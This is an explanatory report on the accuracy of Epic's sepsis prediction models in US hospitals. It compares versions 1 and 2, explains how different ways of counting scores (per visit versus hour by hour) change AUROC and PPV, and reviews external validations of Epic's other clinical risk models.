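The pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Boston and St. Louis, from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

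| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Two weeks later the number had risen again, to 1,504 a day.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. That alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert to at most 14%, which is what the original 953 alerts would come to among the remaining 6,634 patients if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert. The rest of the rise, to 21%, must come from patients who were sicker or who had COVID-19, which causes the fever and fast breathing that sepsis models are built to detect.

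The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that the additional alerts were wrong. Many may have been correct under the Sepsis-3 definition, since viral infections can also damage organs. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could lead staff to give antibiotics, which don't treat viruses.

The effect also varied between hospitals. The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger ones but showed no consistent pattern at the smaller ones. At Michigan, nurses reported that the model was alerting too often, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

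## Did the redesigned sepsis model perform better?

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model ranks patients by risk better than version 1, even when researchers count only the scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Most of its alerts are still false, however. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits, so the improvement is smaller than Michigan's 0.63 from 2021 would suggest.

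### What Epic changed

Epic said it began developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. According to company documents obtained by the news outlet STAT, the main changes were that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, adopted a more common definition of sepsis onset, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

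The new definition is Sepsis-3. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed its first model. The definition came out in 2016, just after the period covered by version 1's training data but two years before Epic released version 1. With the new definition, the model no longer learns to predict which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis. But the training data still count patients as having sepsis only if they received cultures and antibiotics.

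It is unclear how far Epic has removed the influence of treatment. Dutta and colleagues list the medications a patient has received among version 2's inputs, along with age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, procedures and earlier use of care. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model has 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates.

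Version 1 multiplied each input by a fixed weight, whereas version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, and the answers determine a number that the model adds to the patient's total. Training builds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Suppose a patient has a raised lactate and a high white cell count, and starts with a total z of −3.5, a risk of about 3%. One tree adds 0.9 if the lactate is above 2 mmol/L, but only 0.3 if the patient has also just had an operation. Another tree adds 0.5 if the white cell count is very low or very high. The total is then −2.1 (a risk of 11%) without a recent operation and −2.7 (a risk of 6%) with one. A logistic regression would add the same amount for lactate in both cases unless its developer had written in the exception.

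Local training fits these trees to a hospital's own past patients. At Mass General Brigham, Epic set the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The health system's staff matched each input to the equivalent item in their own records and then trained the model. A hospital that orders lactate tests for every feverish patient can have a model that gives less weight to a lactate test than a model trained elsewhere. Hospitals with version 2 may therefore be running quite different models, so a good result at one is weak evidence of how well the model performs at the others.

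### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues collected data between August 2023 and March 2025 at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, six hospitals of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that treats many patients who can't pay. All four health systems had trained version 2 on their own patients and had just started using it for alerts. The researchers defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, ignored scores from after a patient met the definition, and evaluated the model once per visit. To compare the sites fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

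| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of visits flagged (calculated) | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Median lead time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

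At Michigan, staff would have had to check nearly one patient in five, and about seven of every eight checks would have found no sepsis. MetroHealth could have caught the same share of its cases by checking one patient in twenty. The results were worse when the researchers judged every score instead of each visit, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within the next four hours.

The thresholds differ so much that hospitals can't safely copy them from one another. Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25. At Michigan, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, while at the other three systems it would have caught more than 60% and produced more alerts. The score is also not a percentage risk. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. No threshold there gave a PPV above 50%, even among the few patients with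 very high scores.

Oregon's median lead time of 10.3 hours is doubtful. Wong and colleagues report the same median and spread for the longest typical time from arrival to sepsis at any site, but their table lists Oregon's time from arrival to sepsis as 7.2 hours. Their discussion also gives the range of lead times across sites as 1.5 to 9.1 hours, which excludes 10.3. The model probably gave several hours' warning at most sites, but the upper end of the range is uncertain.

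Epic's figures were much more accurate this time. Dutta and colleagues report a range of 0.84 to 0.88 for Epic's internal tests, slightly higher than the range Wong and colleagues report, and they measured 0.89 themselves. At 60% sensitivity, Epic had reported a PPV of 14% to 20%, and Dutta and colleagues found 20%. They suggest that local training may explain the agreement, since models with fixed weights usually do worse at new hospitals.

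Another likely reason is that Epic and the outside researchers now used the same definition of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* provides some evidence for this. It tested version 2 without local training at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals, near Boston, and found an AUROC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospitalizations, which is also within Epic's range. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of cases, and 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

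Neither the Tufts result nor the study by Wong and colleagues shows how much local training helps. Nobody at Tufts ran a locally trained version on the same patients, and all the sites in the Wong study had trained the model. Hospitals therefore have little evidence on whether local training, which Epic recommends, is worth the work, though it is a reasonable precaution.

### Version 1 on the same patients

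The AUROC of 0.63 that Michigan measured in 2021 is not directly comparable with the 0.92 that MetroHealth measured for version 2, because the researchers studied different hospitals and used different definitions of sepsis. Michigan's study also covered only hospitalized patients, while MetroHealth's included people who went home from the emergency department.

Wong and colleagues avoided these problems by having version 1 keep scoring patients in the background after version 2 took over the alerts.

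| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity, lowest to highest site | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. If the same sites had the lowest and highest AUROC for both versions, it rose by 0.17 at the lowest site and 0.08 at the highest. Out of every 100 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, version 1 gave the higher score to the patient without sepsis in 16 to 35 pairs, and version 2 in 8 to 18, about half as many. The PPV roughly doubled, so staff could find the same number of cases with about half as many checks.

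In 2023 Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that customers using the updated model had seen "more timely alerts and fewer false positives", but it gave no figures. The PPVs support the claim about false positives.

Currey and Tarabichi (2025) had already compared the two versions in a smaller study at MetroHealth, using 35,076 emergency department visits and the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues cite the results as an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1. The gain of 0.13 is in line with the later four-system study, but it is only partly separate evidence because both studies included MetroHealth and Currey and Tarabichi worked on both.

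Both comparisons measured the models against Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had used to train version 2 but not version 1. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from testing version 2 on the definition it was trained to predict. A hospital that wants to find patients who meet Sepsis-3 still benefits from that gain, but one that uses a different definition might see a smaller improvement.

### Patients without an early blood count

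Wong and colleagues calculated the 60% sensitivity without some of the sepsis cases. Epic's own tests had found that version 2's scores in the first hour varied too much when patients had no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis definition within that hour and had no count yet. The excluded patients made up from 10% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30% at Michigan.

If these patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at Oregon and 54% at Emory.

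Leaving out cases of sepsis that were present almost on arrival is defensible when the aim is to test early warning. No model could have given much notice of them, and emergency staff are already examining the patients by then. But the software would catch fewer than 60% of all the sepsis cases at a hospital, and fewer still if the hospital's laboratory is slow.

Version 1 can give usable scores without a blood count, but Wong and colleagues also removed the excluded patients from its results so that both models were tested on the same cases. The comparison therefore leaves out any early warnings version 1 gave for those patients.

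### Scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis

Kamran and colleagues reported the worst result for version 1, whose AUROC at Michigan fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only scores from before clinicians began to test for or treat sepsis. Wong and colleagues gave version 2 a similar test. For each patient with sepsis, they stopped counting scores at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture if that came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

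| AUROC of version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

At Michigan, the AUROC barely changed. Among the patients with sepsis whom version 2 flagged in time, the median alert came 7.1 hours before the first order at Michigan, 3.4 hours at Oregon, 3.2 at MetroHealth and 1.4 at Emory. These lead times are the strongest evidence that the redesign improved the model in a way that matters to doctors.

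Comparing version 2's result with the 0.47 still somewhat overstates the improvement. Kamran and colleagues also counted orders for intravenous fluids, and their patients typically met the sepsis criteria after 5 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for Michigan patients in the newer study. Version 2 therefore had more time to gather data before the cut-off. The blood-count rule probably helped too, since many of the patients it excluded must have been so ill that staff suspected sepsis at once. But version 2 also did better than version 1 on this test when both scored the same patients, so these differences can't explain the whole improvement.

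Dutta and colleagues tested the model at Mass General Brigham, where clinicians could not see its scores. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis, which is true for cultures and antibiotics but hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

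The model may depend heavily on lactate results, or on whether someone had ordered the test. A tree-based model can use a missing lactate value as a predictor.

The AUROC may also have fallen because of which patients remained in the analysis. As it fell, the precision-recall area rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which would be odd if the model had simply become worse but would make sense if the analysis had kept mainly patients who eventually had a lactate test. Sepsis is more common in that group, which raises precision, and the patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Wong and colleagues found a fall of at most 0.02 when they used the first lactate order as the cut-off, so the larger fall may be due more to the method than to the model. A hospital that relies on lactate to decide whom to treat should still check this on its own patients.

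### Why the four systems got different results

After Patel and colleagues published their meta-analysis in 2026, Epic told TechTarget that its current sepsis model has "built-in localization capabilities" designed to handle differences between sites (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). Epic also cited the four-system study as independent validation. That study supports Epic's accuracy figures, but all four systems had trained the model locally, and their AUROCs still differed by up to 0.10.

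Wong and colleagues offer several explanations, which can be compared with the figures for each site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis rate before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

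They mainly suggest that version 2 is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. Someone who arrives with pneumonia stands out among people with sprained ankles and chest pain, whereas a patient who develops an infection two weeks after a transplant may have had abnormal readings all along. The figures fit this fairly well, since the model did best at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues also found that the model ranked patients best in the emergency department, less well on the wards and worst in intensive care.

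A related explanation is that Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, which treat more complicated patients. The University of Michigan reported that version 1 had also done worse at hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients. Four systems are too few to separate these explanations, because the referral centres also had higher sepsis rates and longer stays.

The blood-count exclusion explains less. It removed twice as large a share of sepsis cases at MetroHealth as at Emory, yet MetroHealth had the highest AUROC.

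Shorter visits probably helped too, because they leave fewer chances for a false alarm. The median patient without sepsis stayed about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, but 17 hours at Michigan and a full day at Oregon.

The researchers also checked whether the model's accuracy differed by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Accuracy mostly varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major sign of other differences between groups.

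### Alerts that staff could see

Doctors at all four systems saw version 2's alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys whom she would otherwise only have monitored. The patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 criteria because of the alert, and the researchers would count the alert as correct. Version 1 ran in the background, where its alerts could not influence treatment, so the comparison may be slightly biased towards version 2.

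Wong and colleagues think the effect of visible alerts was small because the sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the switch, and because staff were already getting alerts from version 1 and responded to the new ones in the same way. Neither reason is decisive, since version 2's alerts could have added some cases to the count while others that version 1's alerts used to prompt dropped out, leaving the total about the same. The results from Mass General Brigham and Tufts are more reassuring. Staff there could not see the scores, so visible alerts can't have produced the AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86.

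None of these studies tested whether patients did better, but *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, compares outcomes at one health system before and after staff began to see an Epic sepsis model's scores in August 2024. In the four months afterwards, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 1.82% the researchers expected without the model. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected.

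The preprint's abstract does not specify whether the hospitals used version 1 or version 2. The expected death rate is also uncertain because it comes from models fitted to earlier patients. Such models tend to predict too many deaths when care improves for other reasons, as EuroSCORE did in heart surgery. A controlled trial of version 2 is still needed, and the study is a reason to run one.

### How many hospitals have switched

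Three years after Epic released version 2, more organizations were still using version 1 than version 2. Dutta and colleagues report that in May 2025, by Epic's count, 125 health care organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organizations representing 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations remained on version 1.

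## Why does accuracy depend on which patients and which scores are counted?

Published AUROCs for version 2 range from 0.53 to 0.94. Differences between hospitals and between definitions of sepsis explain some of that range, but much of it comes from which patients and scores researchers count. At Tufts Medicine, the same model had an AUROC of 0.86 when researchers evaluated it once per hospital visit and 0.62 when they evaluated its scores hour by hour. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

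### Three patients, two ways of counting

Because version 2 rescores every patient every 15 minutes, researchers have to choose which scores to count. Encounter-level evaluation uses one score per visit, usually the highest. For patients who develop sepsis, that score must come from before the sepsis began. Prediction-level evaluation uses every score and checks whether sepsis began within a set period, called the horizon, after each one.

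Suppose a model scores each of three patients once an hour and has an alert threshold of 25. Patient A develops sepsis eight hours after arrival, and patients B and C never do.

| Hours after arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10 | 31 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 35 | Sepsis |
| Patient B | 4 | 6 | 5 | Home | | | | |
| Patient C | 21 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 29 | 27 | 22 | 18 |

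At the encounter level, the three visits have one score each: 35, 6 and 30. Patient A has the highest score, so the AUROC is 1. The model flags A and C, so the PPV is 50%.

The prediction-level analysis counts each of the 18 scores separately. With a four-hour horizon, only A's last four count as coming before sepsis. Eight of the 18 scores reach 25, but only two of those eight are among A's last four, so the PPV is 25%. A's alert at hour 2 counts as false because sepsis was still six hours away. There are 56 ways to pair one of A's last four scores with one of the other 14. The score from before sepsis is higher in 36 of those pairs, so the AUROC is 0.64.

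The number needed to evaluate is how many flagged patients or alerts staff must check to find one true case. It equals 1 divided by the PPV, so here it is two patients or four alerts. If the horizon extends to the end of the stay, A's early alert counts as correct and the number of alerts falls from 4 to 2.7. But the AUROC also falls, to 0.57, because A's low early scores now count against the model.

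### The two results at Tufts

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both patient-level and prediction-level analyses of the same 31,951 visits between August and October 2024.

For the encounter-level analysis, the team used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole visit for patients without sepsis. For the prediction-level analysis, the team started two hours after arrival and, every hour, compared the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated the model's accuracy separately for each hour of the stay, then averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

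| | Encounter level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that encounter-level evaluation makes models look better than they are. To pick the score for a patient with sepsis, a researcher has to know when sepsis began, which clinicians don't know in advance. The analysis also discards any false alerts before the eight-hour window. Sensitivity is therefore measured over eight hours and specificity over entire visits. Each figure makes sense alone, but the researchers say that an AUROC combining them doesn't correspond to any coherent clinical decision.

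Choosing training times by counting back from the outcome can also make a model less accurate. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) trained models on intensive-care data, choosing times either this way or without regard to the outcome, and tested them under realistic conditions. For predicting death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.83 with the first method and 0.88 with the second.

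The Tufts researchers also explain the result by length of stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model few chances to raise a false alert for them. The median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the analysis used at most eight hours of scores from any patient with sepsis. A quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed more than 30 hours, so they had far more chances to reach a high score than any patient with sepsis.

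Long stays by patients without sepsis can even make encounter-level results look worse. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* applied a model built on American data to 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. Counting every hourly score gave an AUROC of 0.67, and taking each patient's highest score gave about the same. When the researchers shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the times at which other patients had developed it, the AUROC for highest scores rose by 0.08. A reader therefore has to know how long each group was scored to tell which way an encounter-level result is biased.

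### Why four other health systems had higher AUROCs

Wong and colleagues also evaluated each version 2 score separately at their four health systems, using the thresholds that had flagged 60% of patients with sepsis at the encounter level.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, next 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
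| AUROC, rest of the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Number needed to evaluate, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Number needed to evaluate, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Number needed to evaluate, rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

As with the three invented patients, a longer horizon makes the alerts look more accurate and the ranking look worse.

All of these AUROCs are well above the 0.62 from Tufts, yet the alerts performed similarly in the two studies. At a PPV of 4%, Tufts staff would have had to check 25 alerts to find one case within eight hours, which is in line with the 21 to 35 that Wong and colleagues found for 12 hours.

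The AUROCs may differ because the Tufts figure describes a yes-or-no alert at a score of 25, not the full range of scores. Neither team has tested this explanation, but the published figures are consistent with it. The AUROC of a yes-or-no alert is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. In a further analysis with repeat alerts muted, Tuttle and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 7% and specificity of 99%. The mean of those two is 53%, which matches their reported AUROC of 0.53 for that analysis.

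If the Tufts figure of 0.62 for hour-by-hour predictions is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, the other results need converting to the same measure before they can be compared with it. At the four health systems, with a four-hour horizon, that mean ranges from about 0.60 to 0.71, so the Tufts result would fall within the range. The mean for the encounter-level analysis at Tufts is 0.75, so judging the model hour by hour would have lowered its accuracy from 0.75 to 0.62, about half the drop in the headline figures.

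The Tufts team also compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, whereas Wong and colleagues appear to have pooled scores from all hours. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours, and the share of patients with an alert was 13.6% at the first check but below 3% later. Scoring new arrivals higher than patients on their third day therefore improves a model's measured accuracy in pooled data, but not in an hour-by-hour comparison.

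The Tufts average also mostly reflects periods when few cases of sepsis began. By a rough calculation from the published counts, about 70% of its weight falls after the first 12 hours, when fewer than 30% of the cases began. Two hours after arrival, the model had flagged 200 (58%) of the 342 patients who would develop sepsis within the next eight hours, out of 26,498 still in the analysis. This two-hour result is more useful to an emergency department than the average.

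Local training is a weaker explanation. The four health systems had trained the model on their own patients and Tufts had not, but the encounter-level AUROC at Tufts was well within their range. The horizon can't explain much either, since the AUROCs hardly changed between four hours and twelve.

A number needed to evaluate of 35 alerts can mean fewer than 35 bedside visits, because one visit could settle all eight alerts from a patient whose score stays above the threshold for two hours. For version 1 at Michigan, the number was 8 when each patient counted once and 109 when every score counted over four hours. The actual workload lies somewhere between such figures, depending on how the hospital handles repeat alerts.

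### Muting repeat alerts

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which they describe as essentially no better than chance. They suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often have early false alerts, and the mute that follows blocks later alerts that would have been correct.

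With the invented patient A, for example, the alert at hour 2 would mute the correct ones at hours 6 and 7. With a four-hour horizon, the first alert would count as false and each of the last four scores as a miss, so sensitivity would fall to zero even though staff had a warning about A six hours before sepsis began.

Even a correct alert can create misses under the rule used at Tufts. Suppose the model flags a patient at hour 2, and sepsis begins at hour 9. The alert is correct because sepsis begins within eight hours. But the six hourly checks from hour 3 to hour 8 also fall within eight hours of sepsis, and because they are muted, each counts as a miss. The model's sensitivity for this patient is one in seven, although it did what the hospital wanted.

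The AUROC of 0.53 is therefore a poor guide to whether muted alerts are useful. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) used a fairer method to evaluate an intensive-care alarm that goes silent for 30 minutes after each warning. It reported the share of alarms followed by circulatory failure within eight hours, and the share of failures preceded by at least one alarm. With this method, a muted repeat doesn't count as a miss if an earlier alarm had warned of the failure.

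Muting alerts still carries the danger that the Tufts researchers describe. If a nurse checks patient A at hour 2 and finds nothing wrong, an eight-hour mute hides the later rise in the patient's score from 12 to 35.

Muting reduces the workload. At a threshold chosen to give 80% sensitivity, the model in the Berlin study raised 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis. A four-hour mute cut this to 0.14. In a 20-bed unit with no septic patients, alarms would fall from 11 an hour to about 3. The rate for patients with sepsis fell by about the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18, so an alarm was no more likely than before to concern a patient with sepsis.

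### Patients who go home the same day

Researchers also choose whose visits to include. Dutta and colleagues included everyone who came to the emergency departments of Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals, and 68% of all visits in the study ended without admission to the same hospital. These are their encounter-level results under the Sepsis-3 definition.

| Type of visit | Visits | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
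|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department only | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| All visits, including 1,397 from obstetrics | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |

The overall AUROC is high largely because of which patients are compared. Of the patients with sepsis, 74% were admitted through the emergency department, while 70% of those without sepsis visited the emergency department and went home. If we pair a random patient from each group, about 52% of the pairs compare someone ill enough to need a bed with someone who went home. Only about 15% compare two patients admitted from the emergency department, which is the comparison that matters to a doctor on the wards.

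A vendor could thus raise a model's AUROC without changing the model, by testing it on more people with sprained ankles. The same effect probably contributed to the low hourly figure at Tufts, where the analysis shrank from 26,498 patients at two hours to 10,063 at twelve. Most of the patients who had left by then were presumably easy to recognize as free of sepsis.

The AUROC was also lower among patients who needed care more urgently. At Mass General Brigham, it was 0.95 among patients whom triage nurses rated "less urgent", of whom 0.1% developed sepsis, and 0.74 among those in the most urgent category, of whom 18.2% did. When Dutta and colleagues checked each score against whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to patients being more alike in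 units that treat sicker people.

A model can have a lower AUROC in one group of patients and still give a smaller share of false alerts there. At the best-balanced threshold for all visits, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have checked 8.7 patients for each case. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 19.5% of those flagged at the best-balanced threshold had sepsis, or one case for every 5.1 patients checked, because sepsis was much more common in that group. But the model also flagged 36% of this group, compared with 21% of all visits.

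Including patients who go home from the emergency department is reasonable if the hospital will run the model there, because staff will have to deal with false alerts about those patients. It is misleading if the hospital wants alerts only on the wards.

### Which count answers which question

A hospital can choose the count that matches the decision its staff will make.

| Practical question | What to measure |
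|---|---|
| How many patients would go on a sepsis watchlist, and how many of them would develop sepsis? | Share of visits flagged and PPV, counting each visit once |
| An alert has just appeared. How likely is sepsis in the next few hours? | PPV of individual alerts over that horizon |
| How many alerts will each shift receive? | Alerts per shift in each unit, after muting |
| How many patients would a team see on an 8 a.m. round? | Scores at 8 a.m. only |
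| Can the model tell which ward patients are at risk? | AUROC among ward patients only |

Wong and colleagues consider the whole-stay figures useful for decisions such as adding a patient to a watchlist. The Berlin researchers prefer to count every score because hospitals monitor patients continuously. They doubt that horizons beyond about 12 hours are meaningful, since an alarm that early may not prompt any specific treatment. Tuttle and colleagues think neither approach settles the matter and recommend that studies add prediction-level results to the usual ones.

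*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) examines two other ways of counting. A first-alert evaluation ignores all scores after a patient's first alert and treats any later outcome as correctly predicted, so an alert three days before sepsis counts as much as one three hours before. A fixed-time evaluation uses only the scores from one moment, such as 8 a.m., and accurately estimates how many alerts a hospital would get if it ran the model only then. It also gives an upper limit on how many bad outcomes those alerts could prevent. How many they would prevent depends on how much treatment at that time helps, which counts of correct and false alerts don't measure.

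## How often do other clinical risk models fall short of their claims?

Most clinical risk models rank new patients by risk less accurately than they ranked the patients used to build them, but the difference is usually small. About four in five published tests of cardiovascular models found a lower AUROC than in the original data, and the median drop was equivalent to a fall from 0.80 to about 0.77. The AUROC of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model fell far more, while that of some other Epic models barely changed.

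### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed external validations of Epic's models published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for the five models that had at least two studies each. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much smaller each model's advantage over chance (AUROC minus 0.5) was in the external validations than claimed.

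| Model | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's AUROC | Advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 3% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 42% to 55% |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 13% |
| End-of-life care (death within a year) | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 33% |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 56% |

The deterioration model performed as well as claimed. So did a model that predicts death in intensive care, which had a single outside test. In that test, at the Mayo Clinic, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with Epic's figure of 0.90.

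A model can perform as claimed and still raise mostly false alarms. In the largest study of the deterioration model, at seven hospitals, a threshold of 41 gave a sensitivity of 50% and a PPV of 6%, so about 16 of every 17 alarms were false. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the PPV to 14% but cut the sensitivity to 24%.

For readmission, the shortfall comes mainly from unusual groups of patients. The five studies covered seven groups. The model did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.51) for 467 people at Duke who were receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. Its AUROC was 0.69 both for cancer patients at the University of Pennsylvania and for patients at a hospital in Switzerland. The other four groups were general inpatients at American hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.76 and a simple average of 0.73, the same as Epic's figure.

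Narrow patient groups also explain part of the end-of-life result. About 99% of the patients came from one study of adults aged 65 or older, which found an AUROC of 0.82. The other two studies covered 2,154 people with cancer and found 0.73 and 0.71. When results differ this widely, the pooling method gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones, so the cancer studies lowered the average to 0.76. Epic's claim of 0.89 is too high by 0.13 compared with that average, and by 0.07 compared with the study of older adults.

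The same weighting makes the missed-appointments model look better than it probably is. The larger of its two studies, with 92,457 patients, found an AUROC of only 0.58.

The sepsis result that Patel and colleagues pooled covers 922,754 patients, but they come from only two health systems. Nine of the eleven results in the pool come from the hospital network that Lyons and colleagues studied. The other two come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so some hospitalizations are probably counted twice. The sepsis model clearly fell short in both systems, but two systems are too few to show how it performs in general.

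Epic replied through TechTarget that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and customize models locally. The first point is fair and matters to a hospital choosing a model today, because version 2 of the sepsis model does much better, but it doesn't make Epic's first-generation figures any more accurate. Patel and colleagues found only one published validation of any second version, the MetroHealth study of the sepsis model. Hospitals therefore had no comparable outside evidence on whether newer versions of the other models had improved.

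Local training also requires a lot of data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters for version 2 of the sepsis model, which a small hospital could take years to collect.

Another Epic model predicts kidney injury that develops in hospital. When researchers at Mass General Brigham tested it on past patients, it performed worse than in Epic's internal validation, according to the health system's *Commercial AI Tool Moderately Successful at Predicting Hospitalization-Related Kidney Injury*.

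### A sepsis model for children

Sepsis is much rarer among children in emergency departments than among adults in hospital beds. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a test at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. After the model went live, 1,114 of 331,061 visits (0.34%) involved sepsis. At that rate, even a model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would give about 18 false alerts out of every 19.

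The researchers found that the model performed substantially worse than the vendor had reported. They counted alerts as staff would receive them, based on the hospital's threshold and the time each alert appeared. Part of the drop may therefore come from stricter counting, as with the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, and part from differences in patients, records and routines, but the researchers didn't separate the two effects.

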